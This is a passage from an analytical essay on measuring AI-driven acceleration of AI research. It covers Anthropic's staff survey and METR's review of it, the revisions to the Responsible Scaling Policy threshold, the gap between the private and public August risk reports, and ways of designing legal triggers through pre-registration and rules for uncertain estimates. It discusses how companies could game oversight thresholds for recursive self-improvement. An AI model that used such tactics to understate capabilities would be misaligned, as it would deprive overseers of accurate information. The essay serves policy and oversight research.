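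The same staff estimated that AI had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a labour uplift of 2. Anthropic had included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the sample more representative, and it noted that the estimates were lower than in its earlier surveys of heavy users. The model's system card also gave a mean of 152%, an uplift of about 2.5. If a rule had set a threshold of 2.2 for labour uplift, the company would have been below it using the median but above it using the mean.

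METR reviewed the survey in March and April 2026 with access to the questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's main objection was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 49%. The answers can show whether staff thought reaching the threshold was more likely than not, but they can't support a claim that the risk is very low.

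METR thought it plausible that the survey's wording would also nudge staff towards understating what the model could do. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter tier in its safety policy) and told staff at the top that their answers were one of the main inputs to ruling that tier in or out. The table with the most important question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff what the survey was for.

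Five of the 16 participants at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted each of them and later reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic took this person to have been answering a different question and counted the reply as a negative. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. An accurate summary would have been that one participant didn't answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

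METR treated the follow-up conversations themselves, the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to expect that they put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently. None of this is good evidence that Anthropic knowingly skewed the result.

METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their own work, citing the 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. A similar bias would have raised the answers to Anthropic's survey, whereas the survey's framing would have lowered them. The two biases might partly cancel out, but no one knows how large either was.

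METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It published a second version of its review alongside the first, expecting Anthropic to correct the miscount and state that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding.

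### Asking again in one direction

Following up with only one group can bias a survey even when everyone is honest and the conversations are friendly. Suppose all 16 people are undecided, so each tosses a coin to choose between the higher-risk and lower-risk answers, and tosses again if asked a second time.

| Whom the company asks again | Higher-risk answers to expect, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 |
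| Everyone | 8 |
| Only those who gave the higher-risk answer | 4 |
| Only those who gave the lower-risk answer | 12 |

Nobody's opinion has changed in any of these cases. When the company rechecks only the higher-risk answers, it removes about half of them and keeps every lower-risk answer.

Unlike coin flips, real survey answers reflect some knowledge, and Anthropic had a sensible reason to check them, since some people may have misread the threshold. But people who gave the lowest answer could also have misread it, for example by imagining a harder test than Anthropic meant, and nobody asked them. The company could have removed this bias by questioning all 16 respondents, or a random few from each group, preferably through someone who didn't know their first answers.

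The final figure can also come out too low if analysts recheck only the speedup estimates above a threshold, even if every correction is right.

METR suggested that the next survey include more respondents, use neutral wording, offer an option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents choose any percentage, and describe how long participants had used the model. Most of these changes take little effort.

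### Measures that run high

Anthropic's most widely advertised productivity figure is that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. ("Merging" code means adding it to the company's shared codebase.) Anthropic says on the page that gives this figure that it is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

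Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researchers. In the simplest version, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If coding took up a share β of their time before AI, and AI has not sped up the rest, then multiplying code by *M* raises total output by

$$M^{\beta}.$$

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8. Kwa shows that this figure changes surprisingly little if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps mostly with less important code.

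The result is more sensitive to the share of their time researchers spent coding, and to whether AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI. Kwa estimates the increase at a factor of 1.83, though this is very uncertain. Dividing by this factor reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if code rose 8-fold | Uplift if code rose 4.4-fold |
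|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

A company that had to report its labour uplift could therefore report anything from 1.6 to 4.3 from the same count of merged code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range with internal data on how its researchers spend their time. Kwa estimates that doubling the overall pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5, so even 2.5 would not be enough.

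Some of the extra code could also be of little value. Kwa lists examples from METR of things people build because AI makes it easy, including a tool that diagrams how the tasks in a project depend on one another. On the other hand, the formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI made other research work even 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The mix of staff also affects an average per person. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been filling a smaller share of junior technical positions, which could raise average output without anyone working faster. But output also rose among the same employees over time, so hiring can't explain all of the increase. The paper also reports that human attention now limits how much people can use their agents. Even non-technical employees would need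 half their working week to read everything their agents write. If output keeps growing and nobody has time to read it, counts of code or documents will increasingly overstate uplift.

Staff estimates have risen quickly. The median was 2 in the February survey and 4 in the March poll, and in November Cotra wrote that Anthropic's staff informally reported something close to 10. Much of this rise may be real, since the models improved a great deal over those months. But the February survey asked 16 people, chosen to include maintenance roles, about Opus 4.6, while the March poll asked 130 research staff about Mythos Preview. A company could therefore put the figures on one chart to show steady acceleration, or call them incomparable if it were near a threshold. To find out how fast the uplift is growing, it would have to ask the same people the same question each time, as METR hopes to do with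 its own survey.

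## Anthropic's twofold threshold in 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the speedup threshold in its own safety policy. In its public report that August, it had said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. No other AI company appears to have announced that it met a numerical speedup threshold, so this is the only direct case to compare with the banks and the Chinese cities. The evidence is also unusually good, because METR read a private version of the August report in which Anthropic was less sure of its answer than in the public one.

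### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the baseline rate. The pace has to be double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without them. "Extended" means at least three model generations.
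2. It must be "plausible" that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continues, "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, a normal year multiplies computing power by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

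The condition uses the word "expect" without giving a date. A company that expects to double its old pace next month has met it, and one that expects to do so in two years perhaps has too. This allows an early warning, but the company also decides when its expectation is firm enough to count.

The fastest past pace depends on what counts as a generation. The fast stretch from June 2024 to February 2025, which gives a multiple of 1.7, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a revised version of it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company could count those as three generations. If only whole-numbered families such as Claude 3 and Claude 4 count, the baseline has to cover a much longer period, and the average from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a multiple of 2.3. (Both multiples assume that the public capabilities index matches Anthropic's own scale.)

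The other baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, is also ambiguous. It could mean the old trend extended forward, or the pace Anthropic would reach without AI but with today's larger staff and computing budget. METR's central estimates give a multiple of about 2 on the first reading and 1.7 on the second. The second reading makes the condition about causes nearly redundant, because the comparison already removes the effects of hiring and computing power. Cotra's shorter version of the rule, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, omits this baseline.

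"Plausible" is a low bar, since an analyst who thinks AI caused 80% of the speedup and one who thinks it caused 40% could both accept that a substantial contribution is plausible. But a company can still rule out an acceleration by attributing it to human research. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored far above the earlier trend, the company interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's explanation that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the research was sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail. Everyone else could see how fast the models had improved but not who or what had come up with the ideas, so a company that wanted to stay under the threshold would find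 it safer to dispute the cause than the pace.

### How the threshold changed during the year

At the start of 2026 the policy also had a lower threshold, the full automation of entry-level AI research. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, no longer contains the entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

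Version 3.0 described the acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which models improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

On the productivity reading, Anthropic had arguably met the threshold before it made the clarification, since its staff reported a median labour uplift of 2 in February and 4 in March. By October, according to Brinsa, staff put their own speedup at about 12 in informal emoji polls on Slack. Anthropic's choice of reading is still the better one for a rule about how fast models improve.

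The April version also dropped the fixed years as a baseline. Anthropic's recent pace on the public index is roughly three times the industry's pace before April 2024, though the early scores are uncertain and the threshold would still have required AI to be the cause. But outsiders could have checked a fixed historical baseline more easily than an estimate of what Anthropic would achieve without AI.

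In July Anthropic added the second baseline, the fastest past pace. It also tightened the last condition from a trend that "could" lead to greater acceleration to one that seemed "likely" to. Anthropic explained that people had asked about a case in which overall progress was constant or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. It did not want the threshold to cover that case, because whatever was slowing research might keep offsetting the help from AI. The threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

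The next table compares the two versions for four hypothetical companies, with every pace in index points a year. Version 3.1 divides the current pace by the pace expected without AI. Version 3.4 divides it by whichever baseline is higher.

| Current pace | Fastest past pace | Pace expected without AI | Multiple, version 3.1 | Multiple, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
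| 30 | 15 | 15 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 15 | 18 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 18 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Anthropic wanted to exclude the company in the first row. Excluding the company in the last row is harder to justify, because its research moves twice as fast as it would without AI, and it misses the threshold only because it once had an unusually productive period.

Both July changes made the threshold harder to meet, and they took effect one week before the date the August report covers. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, though it will look suspicious to some readers. Anthropic's reason is sound, and the change may not have affected the result. If METR is right that hiring and other causes also raised Anthropic's pace, Anthropic resembles the company in the third row, and its multiple is the same under both versions. The revision matters only if Anthropic's best past stretch was faster than the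 pace it could now reach without AI.

### What follows from meeting it

The policy is a "voluntary framework", and meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop any training or release. At this level, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and regular risk reports with outside review. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats from outsiders, staff and the AI systems themselves. Its industry-wide recommendations are much stricter. For instance, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders could not use its models to help cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards should bind everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

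Anthropic's firmest duty is to have at least one outside organisation review the full risk report whenever the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold.

Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures. Anthropic would then wait until its own measures matched theirs. Neither promise is likely to apply often, because both depend on strong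 evidence about competitors.

So crossing the threshold in August would have added little to Anthropic's obligations under its own rules. METR's access to the company began on 12 August, so an outside review of the section on automated research was already starting. A determination would have extended the mandatory review to the rest of the report. In the cost model used earlier, *C* was small, unless Anthropic feared the publicity.

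The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve each risk report. They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A company in this position can change either its finding on whether it has crossed the threshold or the threshold itself.

### The August report

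Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares when it wrote the report. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its eightfold figure for merged code in June, days after filing to go public. Anthropic also advertised its results on a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The resulting speed rose from about 3 times the original in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

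Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the August risk report on the 14th: AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that Anthropic based this judgement on leading indicators, measures that should pick up a change in pace before the scores of finished models do. Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speedup had come from causes other than AI, but it thought its models had since become a key factor in keeping the pace high.

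The report described the company as of 15 July and covered its Mythos 5 model and an unreleased one called Model 2. The July revision of the policy allowed a gap of up to 30 days between the date a report describes and its publication, so that staff could produce a thorough report without adding last-minute developments. The gap matters mainly when a company is close to a threshold and speeding up, because its answer about whether it has crossed the threshold may be out of date by the time the report appears.

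The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote, as quoted by Brinsa, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

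The two phrases differ more than they seem to. Suppose the central estimate was 1.95 with a standard error of 0.3. The probability that the true value was at least 2 would then be about 43%, or somewhat less if the estimate was probably too high. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the answer was no, when the private version showed that the question was nearly open.

The public wording also fits much lower values. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone with that view could have read "significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" in August and seen no reason to change it, whereas the sentence Anthropic left out would have given them a reason.

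Anthropic's next figures did not correct the impression. In late September, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. The first figure is a lower limit, so it is compatible with 1.97, and neither figure necessarily measures the same thing as the leading indicators in August. But readers of the system cards still had no way to know that Anthropic's private central estimate had been just under 2 since the summer.

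### Three filings in fifteen days

On 26 October Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing spends 90 pages on risk, according to the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that the company planned to list on Nasdaq but had not set a price range or the number of shares by 30 October.

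Zinner compared successive versions of a paragraph about acceleration. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended filing of 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its review of the August report three days later, together with its wider assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

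On 6 November Cotra went further and concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the October evidence, but not the only one. METR's multiple of about 2 uses an average baseline, and it could fall well below 2 if measured against the fastest extended pace, as in Anthropic's policy. But someone who expects the pace to keep rising can still reach Cotra's conclusion under this stricter baseline by relying on the word "expect".

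In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. A day later, in the second amendment to its share filing, Anthropic announced its determination that the company met the threshold. As its reasons it gave the company's overall pace and its expectations for future models, not the abilities of any current model.

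The two statements are compatible, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's direction. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold would imply.

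Those implications are unclear from the policy. The duty to get an outside review applies to reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic had not concluded that any current model was one. On a literal reading of the policy, the determination of 10 November might not yet have required a review. Anthropic also says in the policy that it intends the threshold to match its definition of highly capable models, which suggests that nobody had planned for the company to meet the threshold before any of its models met the definition.

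### Caution, understatement or salesmanship

Honest caution explains much of this record. Anthropic thought its August estimate was probably too high, and most of the researchers who saw the private evidence agreed that the company was probably still below 2. Anthropic also gave the private report to METR, which was free to publish its main conclusions. A company trying to hide a figure of 1.97 would have had good reason not to show it to an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing a lot of alarming information that it did not have to.

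Caution doesn't explain why the public version omitted the private caveat. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That is a good reason to withhold training metrics but a poor one to withhold the admission that a speedup of more than 2 was plausible, which would have told competitors almost nothing about how to achieve one.

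The evidence that the public wording tended to understate the speedup is fairly strong, but it is less clear whether Anthropic was shading. METR's alternative wording shows that the company had at least two defensible choices. If the threshold had been 3, Anthropic would have had no reason to mention a factor of 2, and "nearly twice as fast" would have been the natural description. But the policy requires each risk report to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, so even a completely candid report would have compared the speedup with 2. This requirement does not explain why the caveat was missing.

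The record does not show that anyone at Anthropic left out the caveat to stay below the threshold, either. People who summarise a long document often drop its qualifications, and this report was well over a hundred pages long. The policy's duties for crossing the threshold were also light. Avoiding headlines about self-improving AI would be a more believable motive than avoiding those duties, but no published evidence shows that it influenced the wording.

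A commercial interest in high figures would have counteracted any incentive to understate the speedup. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of Anthropic's business plan and as necessary to avoid losing to its rivals. An investor who believes this should welcome the news that Anthropic has met its acceleration threshold, which the company announced in a document written for investors.

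Other details fit that explanation badly. Anthropic had filed to go public before August, so it already had this motive when it chose the lower-sounding wording. In November it gave no speedup figure, and it put the determination in a paragraph of warnings without publicising it elsewhere. It also declined to say that Mythos 5.2, the product it was selling, met the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic generally downplays the danger of AI in the filing and tries to sound like a normal company. Anthropic even warned that the eightfold code figure was too high.

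Legal caution may explain the November filing better than commercial motives do. US securities law can make a company liable for a misleading omission when it sells shares, whereas a voluntary risk report carries less legal risk. METR had also just said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, the 10 November amendment removed a sentence stating that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The sentence still seems to have been accurate, but lawyers might well have worried that investors would find it misleading. Like the commercial explanation, this is a guess about motive, but it accounts for both the content of the announcement and its unusual location.

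The hardest thing to explain is why Anthropic's expectations met the threshold in November but not in August. The 1.97 came from a leading indicator, so even a small further gain would have taken the company past 2. If Anthropic expected one in August, it could have made the same determination then. It may not have expected one, since it thought its estimate was too high. Newer models later strengthened the case for a lasting change in pace. But Anthropic may also have read "expect" more broadly in November than in August. Only the unpublished forecasts could show whether the evidence or the interpretation changed.

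### What the case can show about a law

METR could compare the public and private versions of the August report, and it objected to the wording. But neither METR nor the commentators who followed the filings identified a false statement, so the case contains no proven deception. It also contains no violation of a legal duty, because Anthropic had imposed the duties on itself.

Anthropic's case shows that a company's public wording can understate how close it is to a threshold even when the threshold triggers only light duties, the company supports regulation, and an outside evaluator will read the private version. A law with heavier duties would give companies a stronger reason to understate. Anthropic eventually declared that it had met its threshold, but it could do so without halting any work. The declaration is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if declaring meant stopping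 its research while its competitors continued.

The delay would also matter more under a law. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, its determination came almost four months later, after as much progress as used to take nearly eight months.

Anthropic is also unrepresentative. Outsiders know about the gap between its two versions only because it let METR read both, and other companies may have larger gaps that nobody has seen. A company that gave METR no access would look better on this measure than Anthropic does. Nobody can tell from one case how common such gaps are.

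A legal trigger would remove a freedom Anthropic had, because a company could not rewrite a statute a week before its report was due. Copying Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" into the statute would allow a determination before the faster models exist, but it would also make a company's own forecasts part of the evidence. An executive who wanted to avoid the duties could ask for a more cautious forecast, and it would be months before any results could show that it was too low.

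## Fixing the method and the trigger rule in advance

Legislators can take many of these choices away from a company by settling them before anyone knows the result. *Pre-registration* means filing a study's full method with an outside party before anyone sees the data. The company still does the measuring, but it can no longer run several analyses and publish the lowest figure. In the earlier example, a company with a true multiple of 2.2 had a 77% chance of getting a figure below 2 if it did that, compared with about 25% if it named one analysis in advance. The remaining 25% is due to chance, which pre-registration can't remove, and a company can still register a bad method.

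A law also needs a rule for uncertain estimates. A figure of 1.9 with a wide margin of error could count as "below 2" or as "possibly above 2", and which reading the law uses will affect how carefully companies measure.

### Evidence from clinical trials

The US government opened a public registry of clinical trials in 2000, and in 2005 the leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. To register a trial, researchers must name its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment.

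Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a measure of heart health other than the main outcome the researchers had named in advance. If they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, about half of the later trials could have counted as successes, which is close to the old rate.

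This comparison of two periods was not an experiment, and other things also changed around 2000. For example, ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new drug had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin checked some rival explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. Registration probably explains a good part of the drop, but nobody can say how much.

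Researchers can also register a plan for a trial and then ignore it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found 58 that needed a correction. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across these trials, researchers left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial.

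All five journals had endorsed guidelines that forbid this. Goldacre's team wrote to them about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. Many of the researchers didn't think they had done anything wrong. In a companion paper on their replies, Goldacre and colleagues found that some believed it was acceptable to specify outcomes after a trial had started.

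A regulator should therefore not expect much from a registry that nobody checks. Under a speedup trigger, the law could say that only the registered analysis counts in determining whether the trigger has been met. The company could publish other analyses and argue for them, but they would have no legal effect.

### How far honest analysts differ

Pre-registration matters partly because competent analysts can reach different answers to the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect.

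The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The spread in their results wasn't explained by their expertise, their prior beliefs, or other analysts' ratings of their methods. None of the teams had money at stake. If a company had commissioned all 29 analyses and wanted to report no effect, it could have chosen among nine that a serious team would defend.

The highest estimate in that study was 3.3 times the lowest. METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, a factor of 2.6, so the speedup data don't look unusually sensitive to the choice of analysis.

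Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and attributed the teams' differing results to an unclear research question. Some teams had asked whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently based on skin tone, while others had measured a looser association between skin tone and red cards. Once Auspurg and Brüderl defined exactly what they wanted to estimate, the results fell within a narrow range.

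A speedup rule can define its measure well with little effort, but a good definition won't remove all the disagreement. METR's alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so a regulator would have to pick one by convention. The convention may be slightly wrong, but it will be wrong in the same way every year, and nobody will have chosen it because of that year's result.

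### A model protocol

The table below sketches a protocol for a trigger based on the capability progress rate. The values are illustrative, but specifying all nine items is important.

| Item | What the company could register |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Growth of a named capability index in points a year, with the assumption about task difficulty written into the lodged code |
| Baseline period | The average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, fixed for the life of the rule |
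| Measurement window | The twelve months to 30 June, with a six-month figure alongside |
| Models included | Every model that at least 50 employees can use, released or not, dated by the day the fiftieth gets access |
| Task sampling | An outside party draws the benchmarks at random from an agreed pool |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test software failed, as judged by someone who hasn't seen the scores |
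| Attribution method | The multiplicative method, with AI's share estimated by an outside party; the overall multiple counts if there is no agreed share |
| Missing answers | A missing benchmark score is run again within 30 days; in a staff survey, no answer counts as "above the threshold" |
| Reporting date | 31 July, using whatever data exist by then |

If each item left just two defensible options, the company could choose among 512 figures.

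Some of these entries address problems that have already come up. Dating a model from when the fiftieth employee gets access makes it harder for a company to speed up research with the model for weeks before its official date. The rule on missing answers would have settled how to count the member of Anthropic's staff who never directly answered the February survey. If the trigger is based on labour uplift, the protocol would need to draw tasks from work records, because the developers METR studied tended to hold back the tasks on which AI helped most.

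Attribution is the weakest entry because AI's share will still depend on somebody's judgement even if a protocol fixes the formula. The fallback at least gives the company a reason to help the outside party estimate that share, since the overall multiple will usually be higher.

Doctors who register a clinical trial don't yet know how the patients will do, but an AI company registering a speedup study sees its benchmark scores every week and already knows what happened in the baseline years. If it registers its method in May for a window ending in June, it has a very good idea of the result. The company therefore has to register its protocol before the window opens, and even then it will know more than the regulator about the models it is about to finish.

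### Stale methods, saturated benchmarks and flattering protocols

The most practical objection to fixing the method is that methods for measuring AI go out of date within months. By February 2026, both METR's trial of developers and Anthropic's automated tests were becoming inadequate for new models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. If a rule fixed the method for five years, the method would soon stop producing useful measurements.

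Companies therefore need a way to amend a protocol, and the international accounting standard IAS 8 is a workable model. Under IAS 8, a company may change an accounting policy if another standard requires it or if the change makes the accounts more relevant while keeping them reliable. The company must then normally restate earlier years as if it had always used the new policy, so that readers don't mistake a change of method for a change in the business.

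A speedup law could do the same. The company would publicly explain any change to its method, an outside body would approve it, and it would apply from the next window onwards. For one report, the company would publish figures from both the old and new methods. If the old method gives 1.8 and the new one 1.5 for the same year, readers can see that the change lowers the figure by 0.3, and the regulator can lower the threshold from 2 to 1.67 to keep it equally strict. Under this rule, Anthropic's July 2026 revision would have applied only from the report after August's.

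Accounting bodies take years to revise a standard, though, and an outside body for AI would have to manage it in weeks.

Saturation needs its own clause because it lowers the measured pace, and a company near the threshold has no reason to replace saturated benchmarks quickly. In the logistic model behind the capability index, the information that a question provides is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance that the model answers it correctly. When *P* rises from 50% to 98%, the question provides about 92% less information. A protocol can therefore define in advance when a benchmark is saturated, and an outside party can hold new ones in reserve. If too few usable benchmarks remain and the company hasn't agreed to replacements, the law could treat the threshold as met, which would give the company a reason to keep the test working.

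A company can also register a protocol at the start that understates its speedup. Before AI helped much, the example company's index rose by 15 points a year on average, but by 18 in its fastest stretch. If the company registers 18 as the baseline, it reaches a multiple of 2 at 36 points a year instead of 30. Measured against the average, its multiple would by then be 2.4. If that multiple grows by 0.1 each quarter, the choice of baseline delays the company's duties by a year.

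That is a substantial gain, but the company can obtain it only once, and everyone can see the choice. A regulator could ask what the protocol would have shown in each of the last three years, which would make an unusually high baseline easy to spot. Applying one protocol to all companies would be better still, since a baseline that favors one company may not suit its rivals.

Another answer is to publish every reasonable analysis. Suppose four choices remain disputed, each with two options, one that multiplies the figure by 1.1 and one that divides it by 1.1. For a central value of 2, the sixteen combinations run from about 1.4 to 2.9. A company free to choose could report 1.4. If the law uses the median of all sixteen, the figure is 2.0, and the company would have to change many of the analyses to move it. The company could still pad the list with low analyses, so somebody else has to draw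 it up.

### Three rules for an uncertain estimate

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the registered method produces METR's slope estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company has no duties if the rule requires the point estimate to reach 2, or if it requires the lower bound to reach 2, since 1.5 is well below that. It does have duties if the rule exempts only companies whose upper bound is below 2, because 2.8 is well above the threshold.

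The wording of one clause can therefore determine whether duties begin, even if no one alters the data. It also affects how hard the company will try to measure accurately. The next table gives the probability that duties begin for various true multiples, assuming normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.3.

| True multiple | Point estimate at least 2 | Lower bound at least 2 | Upper bound not below 2 |
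|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2% | Under 0.1% | 48% |
| 1.7 | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2.3 | 84% | 17% | Over 99% |
| 2.6 | 98% | 52% | Over 99% |

Under the lower-bound rule, an imprecise study protects the company. With a true multiple of 2.6, the company faces duties about half the time. If it runs fewer benchmarks and the standard error rises to 0.5, the chance of facing duties falls to 22%. The company hasn't biased the estimate, and it can truthfully say that the evidence is uncertain.

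The upper-bound rule reverses this. A company with a speedup of 1.4 is well below the threshold but would still face duties 48% of the time. If it pays for a better study that halves the standard error, the chance falls to 2%. Companies well below the threshold would therefore have the strongest incentive to measure their speedup precisely. Until they do, the rule would produce many false alarms, and some companies may be unable to get the necessary precision however much they spend.

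The point-estimate rule lies in between, since noise helps a company whose true speedup is above the threshold and hurts one whose speedup is below it. For a company with a true speedup of 2.3, raising the standard error from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the chance of escaping the trigger from 16% to 27%. Most of the danger under this rule comes from shading the estimate down, because moving it from 2.03 to 1.97 is enough to avoid the trigger.

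A company can also exploit the upper-bound rule by overstating its precision. METR's interval already excludes uncertainty about which models to include, and a company might omit further sources of error and report an interval that is much too narrow. The protocol has to specify which sources of error the interval covers, or the company will still be able to influence the result through the margin of error after losing its discretion over the estimate.

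The choice between the rules depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the true multiple is at least 2, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real crossing. Imposing the duties is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or

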